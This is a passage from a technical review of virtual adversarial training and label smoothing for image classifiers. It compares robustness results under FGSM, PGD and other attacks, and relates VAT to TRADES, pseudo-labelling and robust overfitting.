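Results with few labels depend heavily on how a study sets up the comparison. Miyato and colleagues chose ε for SVHN using 1,000 labelled validation images, as many as the network had for training. Someone with only 1,000 labelled images would probably want to train on most of them, leaving far fewer for choosing ε.

Oliver, Odena and colleagues (2018) reimplemented widely used methods in one framework to compare them more fairly in *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms*. They found that earlier studies had often understated how well a network does without unlabelled data, which exaggerates the benefit of adding it. They also found that methods differ in how sensitive they are to the amounts of labelled and unlabelled data. According to Suzuki and Sato, VAT with the entropy term gave the best results in this comparison.

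Suzuki and Sato ran their own comparison under the same protocol, using CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels and SVHN with 1,000. They gave every method the same network and included the entropy term in VAT:

| Training | CIFAR-10 error | SVHN error |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled images only | 20.35% | 12.33% |
| Π-Model | 16.24% | 7.81% |
| Mean Teacher | 15.77% | 6.48% |
| Pseudo-Label | 14.78% | 7.26% |
| VAT | 13.68% | 5.32% |
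| Adversarial transformations | 11.70% | 3.10% |

Π-Model encourages consistent outputs under random changes to the image, and Mean Teacher encourages agreement with a running average of the network's past weights. Pseudo-Label trains on the network's own confident predictions. VAT beat all three and removed about a third of the errors on CIFAR-10, so it still helps when the baseline is stronger.

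The last row is Suzuki and Sato's extension of VAT, which also searches for the most damaging shift, rotation or stretch of the image. Such changes can move an image much further in pixel space without altering its class. Even random transformations reduced the CIFAR-10 error to 12.71%, below VAT's 13.68%, although VAT did better on SVHN. An L2 ball around each image is therefore a rather crude description of which images should receive the same label, but it matches how researchers usually limit an attacker's changes.

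Terjék's attempt to reproduce VAT was less successful. With the larger of Miyato and colleagues' networks, 4,000 labels and the entropy term, the error was 17.54%, well above the 10.55% to 13.15% they reported. Terjék kept the learning rate constant instead of lowering it late in training, which may explain much of the difference. Training details unrelated to the penalty can evidently matter as much as the choice between VAT and another method.

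### Recent uses

Researchers still use VAT where labels are hard to obtain. In *Semi-Supervised Learning for Lensed Quasar Detection* (2025), Sweeney, Krone-Martins and colleagues used it to search for quasars whose light a foreground galaxy has bent into several images. Astronomers know of only about 650 of these, and confirming another takes hours on a large telescope, but millions of unlabelled quasar images are available.

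Their VAT network reached an F1 score of 0.58 on labelled test images. F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases found, and a perfect score is 1. A competing approach, which compressed each image with a separately trained network and then classified the result, scored 0.897. On unlabelled images the two performed similarly overall, but VAT worked better on crowded star fields, which the other method often ranked highly by mistake. Sweeney and colleagues think this is because its unlabelled training images included such fields. They confirmed one new lensed quasar, which came from an earlier version of the competing approach. By chance, none of the candidates they observed came from the VAT network, so the observations do not show which method finds more real examples.

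The LDS penalty in VAT rises when the perturbation shifts the predicted probabilities, even if the class stays the same. The paper instead describes the penalty as the number of images whose class changes, but such a count would give training no gradient to follow.

VAT can also help when a classifier has to work on data that differ from its labelled examples, such as movement recordings from a new user or sensor. *CPDA* (Ott and Mutschler, 2026) combines VAT with three other loss terms to adapt time-series classifiers to such data. The first is the usual loss on the labelled source data. The second makes the network's internal representations of each class similar in the source and new data. The third encourages the network to make each prediction confidently and to spread its predictions as a whole over all classes.

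The new data have no labels, so the matching uses the network's own predictions as provisional labels. Ott and Mutschler use VAT to stabilise those predictions, so that a small change in a recording does not change its predicted class. On one hand-gesture dataset, their method reached 97.30% accuracy with a convolutional network. DIRT-T, an older method that also combines VAT with entropy minimisation, reached 96.43%. Since both methods include VAT, the difference in accuracy does not measure VAT's contribution.

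## Testing a network trained with virtual adversarial training

The simplest test of VAT is to attack the trained network with the kind of perturbation it was trained on. Miyato and colleagues trained two convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, one with VAT and one without. They computed a virtual adversarial example of each picture on each network, then tested each network on its own examples and on those computed on the other.

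With perturbations of length about 0.1, the altered images looked almost identical to the originals. At around 1, they were badly corrupted but still recognisable, and the VAT network made far fewer mistakes than the ordinary one on both sets of examples. With larger perturbations, the VAT network changed its predictions, while the ordinary network more often kept the original label. Miyato and colleagues considered the VAT network's behaviour more natural because these images were no longer recognisable.

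The experiment shows that VAT makes the network's output change less in the directions it searches, and that the benefit extends to perturbations computed on another network. It does not show how the network handles a stronger attack, such as one that takes many steps to raise the loss on the true label. The test used the same quick search as the training, which does not use that label. Networks can overfit to a weak attack, as Mądry and colleagues found when they trained on FGSM examples.

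The perturbation lengths are also hard to convert into a limit on the change per pixel value. A change of length 1, spread evenly over 3,072 pixel values, alters each by about 0.018, or less than five of the 255 brightness steps. That would hardly corrupt an image, so the lengths probably refer to whitened inputs.

### VAT and label smoothing side by side

In *Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks*, Zantedeschi and colleagues compared the two methods on the same small convolutional network. They set ε to 2.1 for VAT. Their smoothed labels gave the true class 0.9, which corresponds to α ≈ 0.11. In a white-box test, they increased an FGSM perturbation in small steps until the prediction changed:

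| Training | Accuracy | Relative size of the change | Loss gradient on MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 52.07% | 0.202 | 0.0609 |
| Label smoothing | 37.06% | 0.152 | 0.2289 |
| FGSM adversarial training | 56.44% | 0.226 | 0.0748 |
| VAT | 73.32% | 0.308 | 0.0741 |
| Gaussian noise | 73.96% | 0.440 | 0.0244 |

The third column gives the length of the perturbation divided by the length of the image. The first two columns of results probably also come from MNIST, because the VAT network for CIFAR-10 stayed below 70% even on the weakest transferred examples.

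The perturbation needed to fool the VAT network was about one and a half times as large as the one needed to fool the ordinary network. Light label smoothing made the network easier to fool. Training on noisy copies of the images worked better than VAT, even though it doesn't search for a damaging direction. Miyato and colleagues found that VAT beat random perturbations in accuracy on unaltered images, but they applied the random perturbations through the LDS penalty, whereas the noisy copies here kept their true labels.

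The last column gives the average length of the loss gradient with respect to the input. The VAT network's gradient is slightly longer than the ordinary network's, although the VAT network is harder to fool. The label-smoothed network's gradient is nearly four times as long, as one would expect from a less confident network. Gradient length is a poor guide to robustness for both methods.

Zantedeschi and colleagues also made adversarial examples on an undefended residual network and transferred them. In the table, JSMA is the attack from the defensive distillation experiments that changes a few pixels. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

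| Transferred attack | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, smoothing | MNIST, VAT | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, smoothing | CIFAR-10, VAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, L∞ budget 0.1 | 94.46 | 86.79 | 97.53 | 51.55 | 49.90 | 44.16 |
| Random step, then FGSM | 40.70 | 20.28 | 74.35 | 57.22 | 56.68 | 56.47 |
| DeepFool | 92.95 | 84.58 | 96.03 | 77.76 | 75.80 | 68.94 |
| JSMA | 97.95 | 95.86 | 98.26 | 76.85 | 74.78 | 68.21 |
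| Carlini–Wagner | 93.10 | 84.81 | 96.11 | 77.79 | 75.66 | 68.47 |

VAT raised accuracy under all five attacks on MNIST and lowered it under all five on CIFAR-10. Much of the drop on CIFAR-10 probably comes from lower accuracy on unaltered images. DeepFool, JSMA and the Carlini–Wagner attack look for small changes that barely fool the source network, and such changes transfer poorly. Accuracy under these attacks is therefore close to accuracy on unaltered images, and the VAT network is about nine points behind on all three. Zantedeschi and colleagues observed that VAT made the network worse on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and gave no protection against white-box FGSM there.

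A poor choice of ε may be to blame. They chose separate settings for each dataset for adversarial training and Gaussian noise, but list only ε = 2.1 for VAT, taken from Miyato and colleagues. In pixel units, this is more than four times the usual L2 attack budget on CIFAR-10. Their version of VAT may also differ from the original. In their two-dimensional illustrations, they added virtual adversarial examples to the training data with the original labels, instead of using the LDS penalty. If they did the same with images, these results are for a method closely related to VAT, not VAT itself.

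### Results under 100-step PGD

Few studies have run PGD on networks trained with VAT alone. Cohen and Giryes (2021), in *Simple Post-Training Robustness Using Test Time Augmentations and Random Forest*, did so because they needed a baseline for a defence of their own. They used ResNet-34, a residual network with 34 layers, and measured accuracy on 2,500 test images, or 250 for the slow Boundary Attack. They also trained networks with TRADES, a form of adversarial training. The CIFAR-10 results, in per cent, were:

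| Attack | Norm and budget | Ordinary | VAT | TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 94.92 | 94.00 | 86.64 |
| FGSM | L∞, 0.01 | 68.52 | 82.68 | 85.04 |
| FGSM | L∞, 0.031 | 55.28 | 70.36 | 75.80 |
| PGD, 100 steps | L∞, 0.01 | 13.72 | 82.12 | 85.12 |
| PGD, 100 steps | L∞, 0.031 | 0.00 | 20.08 | 71.84 |
| Carlini–Wagner | L∞, 0.031 | 23.44 | 49.80 | 78.24 |
| Square Attack | L∞, 0.031 | 59.36 | 81.32 | 80.92 |
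| JSMA | L0, 0.01 | 68.68 | 80.48 | 69.88 |
| DeepFool | L2, unlimited | 4.00 | 4.04 | 7.68 |
| Carlini–Wagner | L2, unlimited | 3.12 | 4.24 | 0.56 |
| Boundary Attack | L2, unlimited | 18.40 | 15.20 | 22.80 |

The L0 norm counts the input values an attack changes, and the limit of 0.01 here means 1% of them. The L∞ limits of 0.01 and 0.031 are about 2.6/255 and 7.9/255. The Boundary Attack uses only the predicted class.

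At the smaller budget, VAT raises accuracy under PGD from 13.72% to 82.12%, only three points below TRADES, and lowers accuracy on unaltered images by less than one point. FGSM and PGD give almost the same result, which suggests that the VAT network is close to linear within this distance.

The network loses most of its protection at the larger budget. Its accuracy is 20.08% under PGD and 70.36% under FGSM, so testing only with FGSM would overstate its robustness by at least 50 percentage points.

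The network's true accuracy under attack is probably below even 20.08%, because every attack except DeepFool and Square Attack aimed at one chosen wrong class, which is harder than causing any mistake. The TRADES result supports this suspicion, since its 71.84% is far above the 53.44% that robust CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench average under AutoAttack at almost the same budget. Square Attack's result can't confirm or rule this out, because that attack left the ordinary network with 59.36% accuracy, whereas PGD reduced it to zero. The results of the unlimited attacks are hard to interpret for any of the three networks without knowing how large a change each attack needed.

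Elsewhere in the paper, Cohen and Giryes give higher figures for the same VAT network, 54.84% and 58.8% at a budget of 0.031. These come from "adaptive" attacks that take only ten steps and adapt to the random image transformations in the paper's own defence, so the PGD result is the relevant one for VAT.

The pattern on three other datasets is similar. Tiny ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

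| Dataset | VAT, no attack | VAT, PGD at 0.01 | VAT, PGD at 0.031 | TRADES, no attack | TRADES, PGD at 0.01 | TRADES, PGD at 0.031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 70.92 | 63.00 | 15.20 | 53.36 | 52.88 | 46.44 |
| SVHN | 94.44 | 85.16 | 43.28 | 92.48 | 90.28 | 70.88 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 54.68 | 52.36 | 31.80 | 44.44 | 43.72 | 38.44 |

On CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, VAT beats TRADES at the smaller budget because it loses less accuracy on unaltered images. The comparison is a little unfair because TRADES was trained for a budget of 0.031, so it lost accuracy on unaltered images in exchange for protection against larger changes than the test at 0.01 allows.

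### A vision transformer under FGSM

A more recent result looks worse for VAT. In *Supervised Learning Has a Geometric Blind Spot*, Rajput (2026) trained small vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, from scratch on CIFAR-10. The only attack was FGSM, with L∞ budgets. "Noise matching" in the table is Rajput's own method, which penalises changes in the network's internal representation when Gaussian noise is added to the image.

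| FGSM budget | Ordinary training | VAT | Noise matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 70.38% | 79.67% | 81.50% |
| 1/255 | 47.29% | 63.36% | 60.69% |
| 2/255 | 45.41% | 46.66% | 50.80% |
| 4/255 | 44.50% | 23.61% | 45.30% |

VAT did best at 1/255, but at 4/255 it was about 21 points worse than ordinary training. The ordinary network's result is hard to believe, though, because the network lost less than three points when the budget quadrupled. This suggests that the single-step attack failed on many images where a better attack would have succeeded. Rajput also calls the 44.50% an artefact rather than real robustness. These figures therefore don't establish that VAT made the network easier to attack.

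The results do show that the VAT network was weak. Its accuracy of 23.61%, measured under a one-step attack at half the usual budget, is an upper bound on its robust accuracy. Each column describes a single training run, but Rajput puts the variation between runs at about three points, much too little to change this conclusion.

Two other measurements made the network look more robust than it was. VAT reduced the average slope of its internal representation from 34.58 to 5.01, yet the network still failed on three quarters of the images. The network also kept 57.84% accuracy under Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Noise of that size has an L2 length of about 5.5, more than six times that of the FGSM perturbation at 4/255, but random noise is much easier to resist than a perturbation chosen by an attacker, even when the noise is much larger.

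### The tests that are missing

No one appears to have published AutoAttack results, or PGD results with many restarts, for networks trained with VAT alone. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) evaluates its own networks with AutoAttack on 1,024 images at several L∞ budgets. Running the same evaluation on a VAT network would take modest work and would replace most of the guesswork above.

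The test procedure for label-smoothed networks applies to VAT without changes. An L2 version of PGD, with a budget equal to the training ε in the same units, is also worth running. If accuracy is low even under this L2 attack, the search during training missed damaging perturbations. If accuracy is high under the L2 attack but low under the L∞ attack, the training radius was probably too small.

### Stable predictions that are wrong

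A network can satisfy the LDS penalty perfectly and still be wrong. Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019), in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, make this precise with a simple bound. An attack succeeds on an image either because the network was already wrong or because some allowed perturbation changes its prediction. Therefore

error under attack ≤ error without attack + share of images whose prediction an attacker can change

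The last term doesn't depend on the true labels, so unlabelled images can help to reduce it. VAT's penalty acts on that term alone. If the penalty removed it, robust accuracy would reach its maximum, which is the accuracy on unaltered images. For Miyato and colleagues' smaller CIFAR-10 network with 4,000 labels, which had an error of 14.87%, that maximum would be 85.13%.

In practice, networks fall far below this ceiling. Cohen and Giryes' VAT network misclassified 6% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images, and a PGD attack at 0.031 caused mistakes on a further 74%. Wrong predictions matter more when labels are scarce or the unlabelled data differ from the labelled data, because the VAT penalty then extends many wrong predictions to nearby inputs.

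*Unsupervised Robust Domain Adaptation* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) uses "VAT" to mean vanilla adversarial training, so its results are not evidence about virtual adversarial training. Huang, Fu and colleagues adapt a classifier from labelled source images to a different, unlabelled set, and train on repeated-FGSM examples made with the network's own predicted labels. They report that vanilla adversarial training gives disappointing robustness and lowers accuracy on unaltered images.

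Experiments by Huang and colleagues expose a weakness that their method shares with VAT. They added adversarial training to three adaptation methods and tested them on Office-31, a collection of object photographs in 31 categories. Accuracy under attack rose from 34–36% to 56–59%, while accuracy on unaltered images fell from 88–90% to 68–74%. Huang and colleagues argue that wrong predicted labels reinforce themselves, because the same network supplies the labels and learns from them. A network trained with VAT also learns from its own predictions, which change from one training step to the next.

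Huang and colleagues avoid this by first training an ordinary adaptation model, then freezing it and using its predictions to guide a second, robust network. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) likewise found in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* that predicted labels fixed in advance worked much better than a consistency penalty modelled on VAT. Fixed labels stop errors from growing during training but don't correct existing ones.

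### The worst direction and the worst point

VAT searches for the direction in which the output changes fastest at the original image. An attacker wants the most damaging point anywhere within the allowed perturbation size, and that point may lie in another direction.

Suppose the logit gap at an image is 3 and an attacker may change the image by an L2 length of 2. In direction A, the gap falls by 1 per unit of length. In direction B, it falls by the cube of the length, which is slow at first and then steep. At the image, the slope is 1 along A and 0 along B, so power iteration returns A. A step of length 2 along A leaves a gap of 1 and a correct prediction, but the same step along B makes the gap 3 − 8 = −5, and the network misclassifies the image by a wide margin.

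More power iterations do not help, because they all measure the slope at essentially the same place. PGD recalculates the gradient after each move. Once it is more than about 0.58 along B, the slope along B is steeper than along A, and the attack starts to follow B.

Miyato and colleagues found that the measured penalty changed a lot with the first power iteration and then levelled off. This shows that the estimated direction had settled, but it doesn't show that the direction led to the worst point.

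The results under attack fit this explanation. On Cohen and Giryes' CIFAR-10 network, a one-step attack did as well as a 100-step one at a budget of 0.01, so the slope at the image was a good guide over that distance, though it was a poor one at 0.031. Uesato and colleagues replaced VAT's search with multi-step PGD and compared the result with an adapted form of VAT, using few labels and many unlabelled images. Under a 20-step attack, the multi-step version was 6.4 points better on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, but only 1.6 points better on SVHN at 0.01. The datasets also differ, so the budget may not fully explain why the improvement was larger on CIFAR-10.

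### An L2 ball and an L∞ budget

Most of the attacks above limit the change to each pixel value, whereas VAT limits the L2 length of the whole perturbation. If an attacker changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, the L2 length is

√(3,072 × (8/255)²) = √3,072 × 8/255 ≈ 55.4 × 0.0314 ≈ 1.74

VAT therefore needs ε of at least 1.74, in pixel units, to cover every perturbation the L∞ budget allows. With ε = 0.5, training covers equal-sized changes to all values at once only up to 0.5/55.4 ≈ 0.009 per value, or about 2.3/255.

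The mismatch is larger on MNIST. Its images have 28 by 28 pixels, so the usual L∞ budget of 0.3 allows changes with an L2 length of up to 28 × 0.3 = 8.4. Miyato and colleagues got their best accuracy at ε = 2.0, which covers a uniform change of only about 0.07 per pixel. Tuning ε for accuracy on unaltered images will probably give too little protection for the standard test.

Cohen and Giryes' results may reflect the same problem. Their paper lists ε = 1 for VAT on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and ε = 3 on SVHN, but it also mentions 0.031, so the exact setting is uncertain. If the larger values are L2 lengths in pixel units, the attack at 0.01 stays inside the training radius on all three datasets, because its length is at most 0.55. The attack at 0.031 can reach 1.72, which is outside the radius on both CIFAR datasets but inside it on SVHN. At 0.031, VAT kept about 21% of its original accuracy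 on both CIFAR datasets and 46% on SVHN. The Tiny ImageNet result does not fit this explanation, because VAT used ε = 1 there and kept 58%, even though the larger images allow a longer attack.

Raising ε to 1.74 requires the network to stay stable under changes that the test never makes. For example, an L2 ball of that radius contains perturbations that switch three values from 0 to 1 and leave the rest unchanged, which an L∞ attacker at 8/255 cannot do. Too large an ε also lowers accuracy on unaltered images.

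The most damaging L2 and L∞ perturbations also have different directions. If the logits are linear near the image, the most damaging L2 perturbation is proportional to the difference g between the logits' input gradients, so it changes the most sensitive pixels most. The most damaging L∞ perturbation changes every pixel by the same amount. When all entries of g have the same magnitude, an L2 perturbation needs the full length of 1.74 to do as much damage as the L∞ perturbation. When the entries follow a normal distribution, a length of 1.39 is enough, and when a few pixels dominate, a much shorter perturbation is enough. The conversion gives the safe value of ε, which may be larger than a particular network needs.

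### Smoothness on average and at the training inputs

VAT minimises the average LDS penalty, whereas robust accuracy counts the images that are still classified correctly after a perturbation. A lower average penalty does not always mean higher robust accuracy, because the KL divergence measures how far the probabilities move, regardless of whether the predicted class changes. With two classes, a perturbation that lowers the probability of the right class from 0.99 to 0.70 has a penalty of 0.31 but causes no mistake. The penalty is only 0.0008 when the probability falls from 0.51 to 0.49, although the predicted class is then wrong. Training will do far more to reduce the penalty on the first image.

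The penalty also covers only the images in the training set. Robustness on those images may not carry over to new ones, even with a much stronger method. Uesato and colleagues note that an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of the kind Mądry and colleagues introduced has almost 100% accuracy under attack on its training images and 46% on test images. VAT has an advantage here because it can apply its penalty to any number of unlabelled images, covering more of the places where new inputs are likely to fall.

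No theorem establishes how many images would be enough for VAT. *Robustness to Adversarial Perturbations in Learning from Incomplete Data* (Najafi, Maeda and colleagues, 2019), co-written by three of VAT's inventors, lists VAT as adversarially robust but without a generalisation bound, which is a limit on how much worse a network can do on new data than on its training data. The paper derives such a bound for a related method, provided a large enough share of the training data has labels. That bound limits the expected loss under attack over the whole data distribution, so even the related method offers no guarantee for an individual image.

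## Adding the two methods to adversarial training

Protection against strong attacks requires training on strong attacks, but VAT's penalty and label smoothing can still contribute. TRADES, the form of adversarial training that outperformed VAT in most of Cohen and Giryes' tests, is close to VAT with a better search. Most of the protection comes from the adversarial examples, however, so a fair test of either addition compares adversarial training with and without it.

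### From VAT to TRADES

Hongyang Zhang and colleagues introduced TRADES in 2019. For an image x with true class y, the two training losses are

VAT: −log p_y(x) + λ · KL(p(x) ‖ p(x + r)), where r is the worst change with an L2 length of at most ε

TRADES: −log p_y(x) + β · KL(p(x) ‖ p(x + r)), where r is the worst change with an L∞ size of at most ε

The TRADES paper swaps p(x) and p(x + r), but its published code uses the order shown here, according to *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*.

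The formulas differ only in the norm, and the L∞ ball matches the perturbation limit in the usual tests. Implementations also differ in how they search for the perturbation and how much weight they give the regularization term.

TRADES typically takes ten gradient steps where VAT uses one power iteration. Ten steps of 0.007 could cover a total distance of more than twice the 8/255 budget, so the search has room to change direction and reach damaging points that VAT's search misses. Counted the same way, TRADES needs 12 backpropagations per training step and VAT needs three.

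The usual weight is β = 6, whereas Miyato and colleagues left λ at 1. A two-class example shows why the difference matters. Network A gives the right class a probability of 0.80 on the original image and 0.48 after the worst change, so the attacker succeeds. The attacker fails against network B, where the two probabilities are 0.60 and 0.55.

| Network | Cross-entropy | KL divergence | Loss with weight 1 | Loss with weight 6 |
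|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.223 | 0.218 | 0.44 | 1.53 |
| B | 0.511 | 0.005 | 0.52 | 0.54 |

Training favours A when the weight is 1. Raising the weight to 6 makes it favour B by a wide margin, but the answer on the unaltered image is then less confident.

A smaller difference is that VAT holds the prediction on the original image fixed when it computes the penalty's gradient, while TRADES does not. Carmon and colleagues tried both versions on a small network and found no effect on the final result.

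TRADES also resembles label smoothing, because it uses a soft label as the target for the altered image, where ordinary adversarial training uses the one-hot label. The soft label is the network's own prediction, p(x), so it differs from image to image. The KL divergence equals the cross-entropy on the altered image with p(x) as the target, minus the entropy of p(x).

### What the TRADES penalty adds

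In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) trained more than 150 robust networks to measure the effects of such choices separately. Most were Wide ResNets, residual networks with unusually wide layers. The attack combined AutoAttack's two versions of PGD with a multi-targeted attack, using a perturbation budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

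| Training | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 84.85% | 50.80% |
| Adversarial training with a budget of 9.6/255 | 83.60% | 51.81% |
| TRADES | 82.74% | 51.91% |

Compared with adversarial training, TRADES gained about one point of robust accuracy and lost two points on unaltered images. The gain is larger than the variation between training runs (about 0.2 points), but training with a slightly larger budget achieved almost the same gain. The consistency penalty that TRADES shares with VAT is thus a minor reason for its success, since adversarial training comes within about a point of its robust accuracy without the penalty.

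In the same experiments, searching without the true label lowered robust accuracy. When Gowal and colleagues made adversarial training search for the largest KL divergence instead of the largest cross-entropy, its robust accuracy fell from 50.80% to 48.53%. Giving TRADES a search that uses the label raised its robust accuracy from 51.91% to 52.76%. So the label is worth using when it is available, and the advantage of a penalty that needs no labels is that it can also be applied to unlabelled images.

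### Why unlabelled images might help

Adversarially trained networks are far less robust on new images than on their training images, so more training images should help. Carmon et al. and Uesato et al. independently proved that the extra images don't need labels, at least in a simple model.

The model has two classes in d dimensions, one with inputs scattered around a point μ and the other around −μ. A classifier can estimate μ by multiplying each input by its label, +1 or −1, and averaging the results. A few labelled inputs give a noisy estimate that is good enough to classify many unaltered inputs. An L∞ attacker shifts every coordinate at once, so resisting the attack requires a much more accurate estimate. The number of labelled inputs needed for that estimate grows roughly with the square root of d.

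The noisy classifier can predict labels for the additional inputs, called pseudo-labels. If a share e of them is wrong, the average contains about (1 − 2e)μ, which is shorter than μ but points the same way. The random scatter cancels out as inputs accumulate, so the direction still improves. Carmon and colleagues' proof works as long as 1 − 2e is at least 1/6, which allows up to about 42% of the pseudo-labels to be wrong.

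### A VAT-like penalty against fixed pseudo-labels

To test this on images, Carmon and colleagues selected 500,000 pictures from 80 Million Tiny Images, the web collection that CIFAR-10 comes from. They first removed near-copies of test images, then used a classifier to pick the 50,000 highest-scoring pictures for each class. They compared two ways of using these pictures.

The VAT-like method applies the TRADES penalty to the unlabelled images as well as the labelled ones, so the network's current prediction serves as the target. Robust self-training has three steps:

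1. Train an ordinary classifier on the labelled images. This one was 96.0% accurate.
2. Use it once to label all the additional images.
3. Train a new network with TRADES on both sets, treating the pseudo-labels as true.

The attack was 40-step PGD with five restarts at 8/255.

| Training | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES, labelled images only, published network | 84.9% | 55.4% |
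| TRADES, labelled images only, rerun | 84.5% | 54.1% |
| VAT-like penalty on the unlabelled images | 83.2% | 56.5% |
| Robust self-training | 89.7% | 62.5% |
| Self-training without adversarial examples | 96.4% | 0% |

The published TRADES network is somewhat larger than the others, so the rerun is the better baseline. The VAT-like penalty gained 2.4 points over the rerun, and self-training gained 8.4. The last row shows that the extra images alone give no protection.

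Minimising the entropy of the predictions lowered accuracy here, although it had improved VAT's accuracy when labels were scarce. On a smaller network, the VAT-like method reached 53.6% accuracy under attack without the entropy term, 52.9% with a weight of 0.1 and 43.4% with a weight of 0.6. At a weight of 3, accuracy on unaltered images fell to 19.1%. VAT's original setting would correspond to a weight of 6.

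Pseudo-labels worked almost as well as true labels for the additional images. On SVHN at 4/255, robust accuracy was 75.3% with 73,000 labelled images. Adding 531,000 images raised it to 86.0% with pseudo-labels and 86.4% with their true labels.

### Results with few labels

Uesato and colleagues call their approach unsupervised adversarial training. One version uses VAT's loss with a multi-step L∞ search, so its targets change as the network learns. Another uses fixed pseudo-labels, and a third, which worked best, combines the two. The table gives the combined version's accuracy under a 20-step attack, with input changes limited to 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 0.01 for SVHN.

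| Training data | CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels | SVHN, 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled images only | 32.5% | 66.0% |
| Labelled and unlabelled images | 54.1% | 84.4% |
| The same images, all with true labels | 55.5% | 86.2% |

With so few labels, unlabelled images recovered nearly all the robustness that full labelling would have given.

The gain was much smaller when training used all of CIFAR-10's labels and an additional 200,000 web images. Accuracy was 5.07 points higher than with TRADES on a network of the same depth under the 20-step attack, but only 0.77 points higher, at 53.35%, under a stronger multi-targeted attack. A 106-layer network reached 56.30%.

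Differences in image selection may explain part of the gap between this result and the 8.4 points above. Uesato and colleagues found that 500,000 web images gave worse results than 200,000, and attributed this to images that belonged to none of the ten classes. Carmon and colleagues selected images using a classifier with an eleventh class for such cases. Gowal and colleagues repeated that selection with a different classifier and measured a robust accuracy of 57.29% with 200,000 images, 59.12% with 500,000 and 58.89% with a million. Beyond some point, the additional images are too unlike CIFAR-10 to help.

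### Why fixing the pseudo-labels helps

Carmon and colleagues suggest two reasons, neither of which they tested. The pseudo-labels come from an ordinary classifier and are mostly right, so they give the new network good direct guidance. A network is much less accurate during adversarial training, so its own predictions are poor targets. On test images, the ordinary classifier was wrong 4% of the time and the VAT-like network 17%.

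Label accuracy alone probably doesn't account for the difference. Uesato and colleagues deliberately used worse pseudo-labels, made by classifiers trained on fewer images. Robust accuracy hardly changed as the share of wrong labels rose from 7% to 23%. Even with 48% wrong, it was 6.3 points higher than for a network trained on labelled images only. Since fixed labels with 23% errors had so little effect, a 17% error rate is unlikely to explain why the VAT-like method does worse.

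A better explanation is that the network can satisfy the consistency penalty by making less confident predictions on all inputs. A fixed pseudo-label prevents this, because the cross-entropy rises when the network gives that class a lower probability. The accuracies on unaltered images fit this explanation. Self-training raised accuracy from 84.5% to 89.7%, perhaps because the robust classifier learned from the ordinary one, while the VAT-like penalty lowered it slightly. The entropy term also discourages uncertainty, but it rewards confident predictions whether they are right or wrong, which may be why it failed.

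In Uesato and colleagues' tests, fixing the labels worked about as well as letting the targets change on SVHN, and on CIFAR-10 when there were few unlabelled images.

### A related penalty with a guarantee

None of these networks has been proven to resist better attacks. A method related to VAT offers a guarantee, but for smaller changes. Like random perturbation training, it replaces VAT's search with Gaussian noise, and it penalises the KL divergence between the outputs on the original and noisy images. The trained classifier then labels many noisy copies of each input and takes a vote. If one class wins by a large enough margin, a theorem guarantees that no change below a certain L2 length can alter the result of the vote.

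Carmon and colleagues used noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 and certified correct predictions for 63.8% of CIFAR-10 test images against every L∞ change of up to 2/255, a quarter of the usual limit. Without the 500,000 unlabelled images, the figure was 58.6%. Using these images in a VAT-like way again helped less than giving them fixed pseudo-labels. Certification takes 10,000 noisy copies per image, and each guarantee has a failure probability of at most one in a thousand.

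### Label smoothing and robust overfitting

Softened labels are used in adversarial training mainly to counter robust overfitting. During long training, robust accuracy on test images peaks and then falls, while robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising. Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, trained a CIFAR-10 network for 200 passes through the data. Its robust accuracy at 8/255 peaked at 47.8% after 108 passes and ended at 42.5%. The fall is barely noticeable when the training budget is 2/255.

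The simplest remedy is early stopping, which keeps the version of the network that was most robust on separate validation images. More data also helps. Carmon and colleagues saw robust overfitting with the labelled images alone but not after adding the unlabelled ones.

Label smoothing is a plausible remedy because it limits the target logit gap. With ordinary labels, training keeps pushing the model to fit the hardest adversarial examples, even when it can do so only by memorising them.

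Smoothing every image's label by the same small amount does little in practice. According to *Guidance Through Surrogate*, Pang and colleagues found that moderate smoothing makes adversarial training somewhat more robust and that too much makes it less robust. In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared uniform smoothing with their own method, which smooths difficult images more, on four datasets, including STL-10, a collection of photographs in ten classes. They used PGD-based adversarial training and TRADES, a budget of 8/255 and adaptive auto attack, which chooses its starting points adaptively and is different from AutoAttack.

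| Dataset and training | No smoothing | Uniform smoothing | Smoothing by difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 51.80% | 51.99% | 54.03% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 54.08% | 54.02% | 55.19% |
| CIFAR-100, PGD | 27.36% | 27.67% | 29.33% |
| CIFAR-100, TRADES | 28.05% | 27.83% | 29.68% |
| SVHN, PGD | 35.20% | 38.44% | 42.01% |
| SVHN, TRADES | 47.46% | 46.37% | 49.05% |
| STL-10, PGD | 33.12% | 32.05% | 34.75% |
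| STL-10, TRADES | 33.16% | 33.99% | 36.06% |

Uniform smoothing helped in four of the eight comparisons and hurt in the other four. Gowal and colleagues also tried it, separately on labelled and pseudo-labelled images. They expected it to offset the errors in the pseudo-labels, but it brought no improvement in any setting. This is less surprising given that Uesato and colleagues found that such errors do little damage.

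### Features that classes share

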